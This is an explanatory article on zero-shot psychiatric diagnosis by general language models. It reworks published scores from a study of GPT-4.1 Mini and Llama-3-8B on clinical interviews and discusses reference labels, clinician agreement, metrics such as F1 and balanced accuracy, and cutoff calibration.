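# Zero-shot classification of psychiatric disorders with general large language models: performance and failure modes

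## What the models are asked to do and how their answers are scored

Zero-shot classification of psychiatric disorders means asking a general language model to name a person's mental disorder from a text, such as an interview transcript, a hospital record, a textbook case or a web forum post. A language model is a program that has learned to predict words from very large amounts of writing; ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. "Zero-shot" means that the prompt contains only an instruction and the text, with no worked examples, and that nobody has trained the model on the diagnostic task. A few-shot prompt adds a handful of labelled examples, while fine-tuning trains the model itself further on labelled examples of the task.

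Most earlier work on detecting mental disorders from text used trained models rather than zero-shot prompting. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* (Bleuze, Fort and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 201 studies published from 2019 to 2024. Nearly three quarters dealt with depressive disorders, two thirds took their text from social media, and the typical study trained a small model on labelled posts. The reviewers knew of no system from these studies that had reached routine mental health care. Zero-shot prompting needs no such training and therefore no large labelled dataset, which in psychiatry is slow to collect and mostly confidential.

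### One note, several questions

Take an invented note from a patient:

> For two months I've been waking at four and lying there. I don't see my friends, food tastes of nothing, and I can't follow a page of a book. I worry about money all day, which is fair enough, because two summers ago I had ten days when I hardly slept, felt brilliant and spent most of my savings.

The simplest prompt adds a yes-or-no question about one disorder: "Does the writer have major depressive disorder? Answer yes or no." Of the studies that Bleuze and colleagues reviewed, 146 used two-way labels of this kind. In this example, the writer is plainly depressed, but the ten days of elation two summers ago look like a manic episode, and a past manic episode changes the diagnosis from major depressive disorder to bipolar disorder. A model that answers "yes" is therefore wrong, even though the writer's mood is low.

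A second kind of prompt lists options, such as depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder and none, and requires exactly one label. The model has to choose which part of the note counts most, so its answer leaves out the constant worry whether or not that deserved its own diagnosis. If the prompt allows several labels, the scorer can treat each disorder as a separate yes-or-no question, and an answer can be partly right. An open-ended prompt ("What is the most likely diagnosis?") gives no list. It is the closest to what a clinician does but the most awkward to score, because someone has to decide whether "bipolar I disorder, current episode depressed" matches a reference answer of "bipolar affective disorder". Some studies have the model grade severity instead, usually on a scale of three or four levels.

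Scores from different kinds of prompt are not directly comparable, because random guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right but only about one in ten when there are ten labels to choose from.

### The kinds of model

Nearly all of this work uses one of two model designs. In *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models*, Bucher and Martini (2024) trace the difference to how each model first learns language. An encoder model, such as BERT or RoBERTa, learns by filling in masked words from the words around them. It turns a text into numbers, and researchers use labelled texts to train a classifier on those numbers. A decoder-only model, such as those in the GPT series, learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) and answers a prompt by writing one token at a time.

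A fine-tuned encoder can only return one of the labels it was built with, but a decoder-only model writes free text, from which researchers must extract the label. Given the note above and a list of four labels, it may write "bipolar disorder", "burnout", or a refusal to diagnose. An out-of-list answer is any output that matches none of the allowed labels, including a refusal, and each research team has to decide how to handle such answers in scoring.

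Decoder-only models also differ in where they run. An API model is closed and runs on its company's servers, which users reach over the internet. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it on their own machines. A clinic that uses an API model sends its patients' words to another company's computers, which the law, the patients or the hospital's own rules may forbid. A small open-weight model can run on one computer inside the clinic, so the notes never leave the building. It also costs nothing per note once the clinic has the hardware, and it stays the same until the clinic replaces it. Bleuze and colleagues write that large proprietary models make it harder to meet needs such as privacy and control over computing costs.

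Fine-tuned encoders are still the usual baseline for zero-shot prompting, partly because they performed better in early comparisons. Bucher and Martini tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude Opus against several fine-tuned encoders on news, tweets and political texts, and the fine-tuned encoders did better on all four tasks. The study dates from 2024, its models have long since been replaced, and none of its texts were clinical.

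### Where the right answers come from

Two manuals define the disorders. The DSM-5 is the fifth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, published in 2013. The ICD-10 is the tenth revision of the World Health Organization's classification of all diseases, with a chapter on mental disorders. Both use lists of criteria. Major depressive disorder in the DSM-5, for example, requires at least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks, so two patients with the diagnosis may share only one symptom. Both also have rules for which disorder takes precedence, such as the one that determines the diagnosis in the invented note.

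A reference diagnosis is the label that a study treats as correct, and studies get it in very different ways. The most careful method is a structured interview, in which a trained interviewer goes through the diagnostic criteria with set questions. A discharge diagnosis is the one the treating doctor records at the end of a hospital stay. It is based on days or weeks of observation but follows no fixed procedure. The same doctor often wrote the notes that the model reads, so their wording may reveal the diagnosis.

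Labels based on questionnaire cut-offs are easier to obtain. Thirty of the reviewed studies used the PHQ-9 or its eight-item form. On the PHQ-9, people rate how often they have had each of nine symptoms of depression, and the ratings add up to a total between 0 and 27. A total of 10 or more commonly counts as depression. Nobody checks whether grief, thyroid disease or bipolar disorder explains the total, so a cut-off tends to label too many people as depressed. Textbook cases have labels about as reliable as labels can be, because an author wrote each case to fit a diagnosis, but they give all the decisive symptoms and the patient never strays from the subject.

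The weakest method labels posts by forum, so any post in a depression forum counts as depression. A somewhat stricter method counts only people who state a diagnosis. The first depression dataset of eRisk, a series of shared research tasks, counted Reddit users as depressed if they wrote something like "I was diagnosed with depression", but not if they wrote "I think I have depression". Its 755 control users included some who posted in the depression forum without stating a diagnosis, so the same person could be a case in a dataset with forum labels and a control in eRisk. *Large Language Models in Mental Health* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method in which language models label some of the posts, so a test on those labels partly measures whether one model's labels match another's.

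Most studies use weak labels. Of the 201 studies that Bleuze and colleagues reviewed, 137 used their own labeling method or did not explain where the labels came from, and only 17 reported that trained clinicians had supplied them.

### How well clinicians agree

A clinician's label is also less solid than it looks. The standard measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement two people would reach by luck:

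kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The best-known recent figures come from the DSM-5 field trials, which Regier, Narrow and colleagues (2013) reported in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*. At eleven academic centres, two clinicians interviewed the same patient on separate occasions. Each clinician interviewed in their usual way, without knowing any earlier diagnosis, and then filled in a computerised checklist of criteria. The trials included patients with several disorders or unclear presentations, whom earlier trials had often excluded.

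The table gives the kappas for five adult diagnoses. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows the F1 score one clinician would get if treated as the "model" and scored against the other. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines missed cases and false alarms. If each clinician gives the diagnosis to a share *p* of the patients, F1 equals *p* + kappa × (1 − *p*).

| Diagnosis | Pooled kappa | Range across sites | Average share diagnosed | F1, one clinician against the other |
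|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 | 0.63–0.69 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.27–0.73 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | 0.13–0.42 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 | one site | 0.20 | 0.36 |

Regier and colleagues called kappas from 0.40 to 0.59 "good" and those from 0.20 to 0.39 "questionable". Major depression, which most of the language-model studies try to detect, had a questionable kappa of 0.28. With that kappa and 30% of patients diagnosed, the two clinicians agree about 70% of the time. A rule that diagnosed no one with depression would agree with either clinician just as often.

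Clinicians disagree partly because disorders overlap. If one clinician finds full criteria for four disorders and a colleague attributes all the symptoms to post-traumatic stress disorder, they agree on the trauma diagnosis and disagree on the other three. Patients may also give different accounts on different days. Structured interviews help somewhat. *A pilot randomized trial comparing face-to-face and internet-based unified transdiagnostic treatment* cites kappas of 0.61 to 0.81 from a meta-analysis of the SCID, a widely used structured interview, but only 0.34 for anxiety disorders in Iranian samples.

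A more recent experiment used no interview, which makes it the closer comparison for a language model. In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) gave written cases to 1,038 doctors working in psychiatry in 19 countries and asked for one diagnosis from a list of 30. Two doctors reading the same case agreed about 55% of the time. After correction for chance, agreement was 0.48 on a scale that reads like kappa, and years of experience made no significant difference. The doctors matched the reference diagnosis in 66% of assessments, but the rate was 94% for the bipolar case and between 37% and 54% for the three schizophrenia cases. In one schizophrenia case, more doctors chose obsessive–compulsive disorder (41%) than schizophrenia (37%), so a reference label set by majority vote would have differed from the diagnosis intended by the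 experts who wrote the case.

How to interpret a model's score depends on where the labels came from. If the labels are a single clinician's diagnoses of major depression, an F1 of 0.50 may be as good as a second clinician would achieve, and even a model that always named the true disorder would lose points wherever the first clinician was wrong. A model can outscore a second clinician if it picks up the labelling clinician's habits or reads notes that the clinician wrote with the diagnosis already in mind. A score of 0.95 against one clinician's depression labels is therefore a reason to check for leakage before treating the score as evidence of accuracy.

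### How the answers become a score

Half of the 135 papers on mental health that Arnaout, Goel and colleagues (2026) examined in *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health* relied only on standard measures such as accuracy and F1. These measures all come from the confusion matrix, a table that counts how often each answer met each true label. For any one disorder, the matrix reduces to four numbers: true positives (TP, cases the model found), false negatives (FN, cases it missed), false positives (FP, people it wrongly gave the disorder) and true negatives (TN, people it rightly cleared). The usual measures are then:

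- accuracy = correct answers / all answers
- recall, or sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)
- specificity = TN / (TN + FP)
- precision, or positive predictive value = TP / (TP + FP)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)
- macro-F1 = the sum of the classes' F1 scores / the number of classes
- weighted F1 = the sum, over the classes, of (class size / all cases) × F1
- balanced accuracy = the sum of the classes' recalls / the number of classes

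F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is closer to the lower of the two. A model that labels everyone as having the disorder therefore gets a low F1 if the disorder is rare, but a high one if most people in the data have it. With two classes, balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 notes, of which 800 have a reference diagnosis of depression, 150 of anxiety and 50 of bipolar disorder, and a classifier answers "depression" every time. Its accuracy is 0.80. For depression, its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.80, which gives an F1 of 0.89. For anxiety and bipolar disorder, which it never predicts, its F1 is 0. (Precision is strictly undefined for a label the classifier never uses, but the convention is to count the F1 as 0.) Weighted F1, which weights each label's F1 by its share of the notes, is 0.71. Macro-F1, which weights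 the three labels equally, is 0.30. Balanced accuracy is 0.33, the same as expected from random guessing among three labels.

The classifier is useless, and two of the four summary scores look respectable. Compare it with a second invented classifier that does read the notes and makes plenty of mistakes:

| Answer given | True depression (800) | True anxiety (150) | True bipolar disorder (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
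| Depression | 600 | 30 | 10 |
| Anxiety | 120 | 105 | 5 |
| Bipolar disorder | 80 | 15 | 35 |

| Measure | Always "depression" | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| Kappa | 0.00 | 0.42 |

The classifier that ignores the text has the higher accuracy. The other classifier has the higher weighted F1, but by only six points. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics and a Critical Reflection*, groups weighted F1 with accuracy because the largest class dominates both. Opitz also shows that weighted F1 can occasionally rise when a classifier makes an additional error, and finds no clear reason to prefer it to accuracy. Balanced accuracy is useful because it does not change when the mix of disorders changes, provided the classifier's recall for each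 disorder stays the same.

In the row for bipolar disorder, the second classifier finds 35 of the 50 cases (recall 0.70) and correctly clears 855 of the 950 people without the disorder (specificity 0.90). It wrongly labels the other 95 as bipolar, so only 35 of the 130 people it labels bipolar have the disorder (precision 0.27). With the same recall and specificity, precision would be even lower for a rarer disorder.

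### Weak points of macro-F1

Macro-F1 is the better guide when one diagnosis dominates the data, but the name covers two formulas. Some researchers average the classes' F1 scores, while others average precision and recall over the classes and then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. For the second classifier above, the latter method gives 0.63 instead of 0.59. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, showed that the gap can reach 0.5 and can change which classifier scores higher. Opitz checked 42 overviews of shared classification tasks and found that under a quarter printed a formula for their measure. Scores can also differ because some software counts every out-of-list answer as another class and so divides the total by a larger number.

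When a class has few cases, one or two answers can change macro-F1 sharply. If the clinic's collection had only 100 notes in the same proportions, 5 would be bipolar. If the always-depression classifier then got one of those 5 right and changed nothing else, its accuracy would rise from 0.80 to 0.81 and its macro-F1 from 0.30 to 0.41. A ten-point difference in macro-F1 between two models is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many cases the rarest class had.

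Macro-F1's equal weights also don't reflect the consequences for patients. A rare and dangerous condition counts as much as a rare and mild one, and within each class F1 treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) assessed 32 measures for medical models with a yes-or-no outcome against two requirements. The correct probabilities should earn the best expected score, and the measure should either be purely statistical or properly weigh the consequences of errors. F1 was the only measure that failed both. It also leaves out true negatives, the people correctly cleared, so its value depends on which outcome counts as "positive". The paper's example, a model for ovarian tumours, has an F1 of 0.82 for finding malignant tumours; for finding benign ones in the same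 894 patients, its F1 works out at 0.76.

Their alternative, a measure called net benefit, weighs false positives against true positives according to the decision the model informs. For the tumour model, a commonly recommended threshold accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each cancer properly treated. Net benefit is then the number of true positives minus one ninth of the number of false positives, all divided by the number of patients. A psychiatric service would have to choose its own ratio, for instance how many unneeded assessments it would accept to find one more person with bipolar disorder, and that ratio would differ between disorders and probably between clinics.

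## Interviews with 553 adults: one model misses most cases, another flags almost everyone

*AI-Powered Early Diagnosis of Mental Health Disorders from Real-World Clinical Conversations* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025) tested two general language models on interviews with 553 American adults. The reference diagnoses came from the SCID, the structured interview mentioned above, so they are about as good as psychiatric labels get. GPT-4.1 Mini missed most of the people with depression, while Llama-3-8B flagged nine in ten of all participants.

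### What the models read and what the prompt asked

The participants came from several studies of people facing hardships such as stress at work, chronic illness or trauma. Everyone answered five questions in the same order: what they did the day before, a recent difficult event, how they coped with it, another unpleasant event, and a recent good one. They spoke for up to three minutes on each, and the transcripts averaged 2,955 words. One firefighter described a morning with two sons, a first big incident and the first baby the crew delivered.

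None of the five questions asked about symptoms. The SCID covered those separately, and the models received only the stories. Someone with depression who spends the 15 minutes talking about work and family may say nothing that indicates it, so probably no reader could have achieved a recall of 1. No clinicians read the transcripts for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall is due to the models.

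In the published prompt, the model is an assistant to mental health professionals and must "determine whether there are signs of a psychiatric disorder". It may answer only "Prediction: Yes" or "Prediction: No", without explanation. The prompt doesn't name a disorder. Zhu and colleagues call this the standard prompt for all models and disorders, but they also write that GPT-4.1 Mini received prompts tailored to each disorder. These two statements contradict each other for GPT-4.1 Mini, and its scores fit the second one better.

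GPT-4.1 Mini is a small API model that OpenAI released in April 2025. Llama-3-8B-Instruct is an open-weight model that Meta released in April 2024. For Llama, the researchers cut each transcript into overlapping pieces of 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, ran the prompt on each piece, and averaged the results into a single yes or no per person. The main Llama results use 1,024-token pieces.

### Working back from three published scores

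For depression, GPT-4.1 Mini had an accuracy of 0.865, a recall of 0.284 and an F1 of 0.380. Llama had an accuracy of 0.224, a recall of 0.938 and an F1 of 0.259. The paper doesn't report specificity, precision or the exact prevalence, only that positive cases make up around 20% of the data or less. All three can be calculated from the published scores.

In the formula F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), FP + FN is simply the number of errors. Divide everything by the number of people and write *p* for the prevalence. The true positives become *p* × recall and the errors become 1 − accuracy, so:

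F1 = (2 × *p* × recall) / (2 × *p* × recall + 1 − accuracy)

Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (2 × recall × (1 − F1))

For GPT-4.1 Mini this is 0.380 × 0.135 / (2 × 0.284 × 0.620), or 0.146. Llama's scores give 0.145. *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group on the same interviews, confirms the result. It counted 81 people with major depression among 555, or 14.6%.

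A program that answered "no" for everyone would therefore have an accuracy of 0.854, about one percentage point below GPT-4.1 Mini's 0.865. The model's scores are consistent with 23 depressed people found, 58 missed and 17 false alarms, which means it labels six more of the 555 people correctly than that program would.

Specificity follows from the fact that accuracy is the sum of two parts, *p* × recall and (1 − *p*) × specificity:

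specificity = (accuracy − *p* × recall) / (1 − *p*)

Specificity is (accuracy − prevalence × recall) / (1 − prevalence), which gives (0.865 − 0.146 × 0.284) / 0.854 = 0.96 for GPT-4.1 Mini and (0.224 − 0.146 × 0.938) / 0.854 = 0.10 for Llama. Precision is recall × F1 / (2 × recall − F1), which gives 0.57 for GPT-4.1 Mini and 0.15 for Llama.

In the table below, the first three columns of scores come from the paper, and the other four are calculated from them. The last row shows the program that always answers "no", and the rows in between show variants discussed later.

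| Classifier (depression) | Accuracy | Recall | F1 | Specificity | Precision | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini, zero-shot | 0.865 | 0.284 | 0.380 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3-8B, zero-shot | 0.224 | 0.938 | 0.259 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3-8B, chain-of-thought | 0.626 | 0.388 | 0.230 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 0.712 | 0.333 | 0.273 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
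| RoBERTa with XGBoost | 0.830 | 0.214 | 0.261 | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.640 | 0.786 | 0.379 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Always "no" | 0.854 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | 0.50 | 0.46 |

GPT-4.1 Mini is better than its tiny lead in accuracy suggests. When it answers "yes", the person has depression 57% of the time, about four times the base rate. But it answers "yes" for only about 40 of 555 people. Llama's "yes" is almost uninformative, because 15% of the people it flags are depressed, compared with 14.5% of all participants.

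### The same answers, scored three times

For post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), GPT-4.1 Mini had an accuracy of 0.812, a recall of 0.192 and an F1 of 0.315. The prevalence works out at 22.5%, so always answering "no" would give an accuracy of about 0.775. GPT-4.1 Mini's specificity was about 0.99. It flagged about 27 people, three of them wrongly, and missed 101 of the 125 people with PTSD. Llama had an accuracy of 0.306, a recall of 0.960, an F1 of 0.385 and a specificity of about 0.11.

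The published anxiety scores for GPT-4.1 Mini (accuracy 0.865, recall 0.284, F1 0.314) contain a mistake. About 27% of participants had an anxiety disorder, so a model that finds only 28.4% of them mislabels at least 19% of all participants, and its accuracy can't exceed 0.81. The accuracy and recall are identical to the model's depression scores, so someone probably copied those figures into the wrong column. Llama's anxiety scores (accuracy 0.336, recall 0.946, F1 0.433) are consistent with one another.

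Converted back into numbers of people, Llama's scores fit 75 true positives and 424 false alarms for depression, 120 and 379 for PTSD, and 140 and 359 for anxiety. Each pair adds up to 499 people flagged out of 553. The total is also the same for all three disorders at the other piece lengths, with 535 people flagged using 512-token pieces and 443 using 2,048-token pieces. Llama almost certainly answered the general question about "a psychiatric disorder" once per person, and the researchers then scored that one set of answers against three diagnoses.

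A model that answered this question perfectly would still have poor precision and accuracy when scored this way. *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* reports that 286 of the 555 participants had some current mental disorder. If a model said "yes" to exactly those 286, then as a test for depression it would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.28 and an accuracy of 0.63, far below the accuracy of always answering "no". Part of Llama's poor accuracy therefore comes from the mismatch between question and label. But Llama flagged 499 people when at most 286 had any disorder, so at least 213 of its flags were wrong even as answers to the question in the prompt.

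The paper's abstract describes especially strong performance on PTSD, with "up to 89% accuracy and 98% recall", but these figures come from different models. A classifier trained on RoBERTa-type embeddings had 89% accuracy but only 28.6% recall, while Llama with 512-token pieces had 98% recall but only 25.1% accuracy.

### Letting the model reason, and training it

Zhu and colleagues also tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This made Llama flag fewer people for depression but hardly helped it tell who was depressed. Its accuracy rose from 0.224 to 0.626, while its recall fell from 0.938 to 0.388. By calculation, the share of people it flagged dropped from 90% to 34%, and balanced accuracy went from 0.52 to 0.53. For PTSD (accuracy 0.559, recall 0.280, F1 0.223) and anxiety (accuracy 0.561, recall 0.318, F1 0.279), balanced accuracy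 was slightly below the 0.50 expected from random guessing.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the model's own unchanged. They trained one version per disorder on 80% of the participants and tested it on the rest. Accuracy rose again, to 0.712 for depression, but recall stayed low at 0.333. The PTSD version found 19% of cases and the anxiety version found 22%.

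The encoder baselines used RoBERTa or a larger relative. In the simpler setup, the researchers left the encoder unchanged and trained only a small classifier on its output, such as logistic regression or XGBoost (a method that combines many decision trees). These classifiers mostly had high accuracy and low recall, like GPT-4.1 Mini. Fine-tuning RoBERTa itself with LoRA worked better. The fine-tuned model found 79% of depression cases with a specificity of about 0.62, and it had the highest F1 of any method for PTSD (0.450) and anxiety (0.563).

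Its F1 for depression is 0.379, almost the same as GPT-4.1 Mini's 0.380. But one model finds 28% of depressed people and rarely raises a false alarm, while the other finds 79% and wrongly flags more than a third of everyone else. F1 alone doesn't show this difference, and a clinic would use the two models for quite different purposes, if at all.

The encoder results also rest on very few people. Every recall the paper reports for them on depression (0.071, 0.214, 0.286, 0.357, 0.429, 0.786, 0.857) is a multiple of one fourteenth, and every accuracy is a whole percentage. That fits a test set of 100 people, 14 of them depressed. With so few cases, one more or one fewer depressed person identified changes recall by about seven points. For the fine-tuned RoBERTa, which identified 11 of the 14, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.92.

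Raising the rank, which sets the number of added parameters, from 16 to 32 increased RoBERTa's recall for depression from 0.286 to 0.786, meaning it found seven more people with depression. The main results use rank 32 for depression and rank 16 for the other two disorders. The researchers probably picked these ranks after seeing the test scores, in which case the results overstate how well the method works. The 89% accuracy for PTSD also makes the method look better than it is. The classifier found 4 of 14 people with PTSD and raised one false alarm, while answering "no" for everyone would have scored 86% on that test set.

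GPT-4.1 Mini and untrained Llama, by contrast, classified the full sample, so the zero-shot and trained models were compared on different groups of people. The gap in recall is so wide that the fine-tuned RoBERTa probably does find more cases than GPT-4.1 Mini, but the study can't show how many more.

### Why untrained yes/no answers lean one way

Fine-tuning on labelled cases teaches a classifier roughly how common each label is, unless the researchers rebalance the data. A zero-shot model gets no information about whether depression occurs in one transcript in seven or one in two, and how much evidence is enough for a "yes" depends on the model rather than the prompt.

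Stating the prevalence in the prompt seems unlikely to fix this, judging by a test on another task. *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (2026) reports a test in which models decided whether to include or exclude research papers and were told the true share of relevant ones. When a Llama model judged papers one at a time, this information changed between 0.9% and 2.3% of its decisions, in no consistent direction.

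Models can also favour some answer words regardless of the text. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 one negative and one positive film comment as examples, then asked it to classify the text "N/A". An unbiased model would have split its probability evenly, but GPT-3 put 61.8% on "Positive". In a task with 14 equally common topics, it chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist", and it tended to favour topics with more common names. The paper's correction divides each answer's probability by the probability that the same answer gets for "N/A", then picks the answer with the highest result. This raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

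GPT-3 is long obsolete, but some newer models also favor one answer over the other. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models yes/no questions about what follows from words such as "probably" and "might", with step-by-step reasoning switched off where possible. Claude Opus 4.7 was right on 82% of the questions whose answer was "no" and 57% of those whose answer was "yes". A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model favored "yes", getting 7% of the "no" questions and 90% of the "yes" questions right. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 50% on both kinds of question. Many of the questions contained awkward negations, so these figures don't carry over to psychiatric interviews.

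The form of the question also affects the answers. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) reworded questions about legal texts, replacing a choice between two named options with yes or no. In English, all five models then chose the option corresponding to "no" more often. For GPT-4o, such answers rose from 1,265 to 2,145 out of 3,394. German and Polish showed no clear pattern. A psychiatric test using first-person accounts of personality disorders suggests a similar tendency in the older OpenAI models. In *Patterns vs. Patients* (2025), GPT-4o wrongly called cases healthy ten times and GPT-4.1 five times, compared with two or three times for each GPT-5 version.

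GPT-4.1 Mini's tendency to answer "no" fits these findings, but Llama's frequent "yes" answers don't. Llama-3.1-8B, a closely related model, shifted towards "no" in Braun's study and showed almost no bias either way in the test by Hasan and colleagues. A built-in bias towards the word "yes" is therefore a weak explanation for the 499 flags.

The prompt is a better explanation for the number of people flagged. It asked for "signs" of a disorder, which is a much lower bar than a diagnosis, and two of the five interview questions asked directly for unpleasant events. A piece of transcript that covers only a bad event will often contain signs of some disorder. Longer pieces, which mix good and bad events, produced fewer flags. With the shortest pieces, Llama flagged 535 participants and found 76 of the 80 depressed people in its sample, while picking 535 at random would have found about 77.

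The later experiment supports this reading. *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* used a separate question for each disorder and let the model write two or three sentences before answering. A Llama 3 model then reached an accuracy of 0.80 for depression, which it could not have done if it had flagged nine in ten people. Several things changed at once, so we can't attribute the improvement to the wording alone. The accuracy was also still below the 0.854 that comes from always answering "no". Of the five models in that paper, only GPT-4.1 Mini, at 0.86, beat that baseline for depression, while GPT-5 Mini roughly equalled it. For anxiety, the best accuracy was 0.72, below the baseline of 0.73.

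All five models were also more accurate at classifying depression in men than in women (0.91 against 0.82 for GPT-4.1 Mini). A difference in prevalence alone could produce such a gap, because a model that nearly always answers "no" would make more errors among women if depression was more common among them.

To study GPT-4.1 Mini's misses, the researchers counted words in the short explanations that referred to symptoms, impaired functioning, or protective circumstances such as coping or family support. Explanations for missed PTSD cases contained an average of 6.3 symptom words, compared with 4.7 for cases the model found. Those for missed anxiety cases had more symptom words and more protective ones, while those for missed depression cases mentioned impairment less often. The researchers interpret these patterns to mean that the model often identifies symptoms but gives them less weight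 when the person seems to be managing.

That is plausible, and a clinician would recognise the mistake, since people with PTSD often hold down jobs. But the word counts are weak evidence for it. The paper's sample explanation includes the phrase "no clear reports of persistent low mood, anhedonia, hopelessness", which names symptoms only to say they were not clearly reported. The published keyword list has no rule for such denials, so a model that listed symptoms it didn't find would produce the same counts as one that found them and set them aside.

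### Adding a cutoff

With a hard yes or no, a clinic that finds GPT-4.1 Mini too cautious can do little except reword the prompt and hope. A score would let it choose. Before a model writes a word, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Researchers can read off the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" at the point where the answer belongs and compute:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

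The ordinary answer roughly corresponds to a cutoff of 0.5. If a clinic lowers the cutoff to 0.2, the model flags more people, which raises recall and lowers specificity. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, GPT-3 called far too many film comments positive. Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.68 brought its accuracy to 94%, with no change to the model or the prompt.

Later researchers have tried to correct this bias without labelled examples. *Batch Calibration* (2023) points out that "N/A" isn't always neutral, because a model asked whether one sentence follows from another may decide that "N/A" follows from "N/A". *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that the main corrections all move the cutoff and differ only in where they put it. Batch calibration, for instance, puts it at the average score of the texts being tested. That suits tasks with two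 equally common answers, but in a group where 15% are depressed, it could easily flag close to half.

A clinic therefore needs labelled cases, ideally from its own patients, to choose a cutoff, and a second labelled group to check the result. It also needs the model's probabilities, which anyone running an open-weight model can read, but which API users can see only if the company exposes them. Asking the model how confident it is doesn't work well. In *DepressLLM*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that performance got worse when they kept only the answers with high self-reported confidence. When they calculated confidence from token probabilities instead, their fine-tuned model's accuracy rose from 72.8% on all 740 test cases to 92.9% on the most confident 11.5%.

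Asking the model for a number instead of a yes or no also gives an adjustable score. In the same study, GPT-4.1, without any training on the task, estimated each person's PHQ-9 total from spoken memories. Its AUC was 0.724, compared with 0.692 when it answered a yes/no question. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen depressed person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without depression, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

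Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Detection at the Point of Care*, applied this approach to 1,108 recorded primary care visits. The open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B gave each visit a depression score between 0 and 1, and the researchers chose the cutoff with the highest F1. Recall was 0.739 and precision 0.398, which implies a specificity of about 0.67. These figures would probably be somewhat lower for new patients, because the researchers chose the cutoff using the same visits. The reference labels were PHQ-9 totals of 10 or more, a weaker standard than the SCID. Even so, this balance is far more usable than a recall of 0.28 with a specificity of 0.96, or a recall of 0.94 with a specificity of 0.10.

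Moving a cutoff only helps if depressed people tend to get higher scores than people without depression. GPT-4.1 Mini's answers suggest that they do. Llama's balanced accuracy was 0.52, where chance is 0.5, so moving its cutoff may help little.

### The case for high recall

Zhu and colleagues treat recall as a primary measure because a missed case can delay care. They add that depression, anxiety and PTSD often occur together, so even one positive flag might make a person more aware of their condition and lead them to seek advice. On this view, a model with high recall could serve as an early warning even if many of its flags are wrong.

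The argument is sound for a test that also clears a good share of healthy people. But always answering "yes" also gives perfect recall, so a test's usefulness depends on how much its result changes the chance of depression. Of all participants, 14.5% had depression, compared with 15.0% of those Llama flagged and 9.3% (5 of 54) of those it cleared. Llama flagged 424 of the 473 participants without depression, and in a clinic each of them might take an assessment slot from someone else on the waiting list.

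The PHQ-9, the usual depression questionnaire, performs much better. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* cites a meta-analysis of 44,503 participants in which a PHQ-9 cutoff of 10 had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85 against semi-structured interviews. In this sample, a positive result would raise the chance of depression from about 15% to 49%, and a negative one would lower it to 3%. The PHQ-9 would flag about 139 of the 553 people, including 68 of the 80 who were depressed. Llama identified seven more of the depressed people than that, but it flagged 360 more people overall.

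The abstract nevertheless concludes that such models can offer "substantial improvements over traditional self-report screening tools". The study includes no questionnaire scores for its participants, so the PHQ-9 figures come from other groups. The PHQ-9 might perform worse in this group, but its specificity would have to fall from 0.85 to about 0.10 for Llama to match it.

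## Records of 9,923 psychiatric inpatients: high weighted scores and low macro averages

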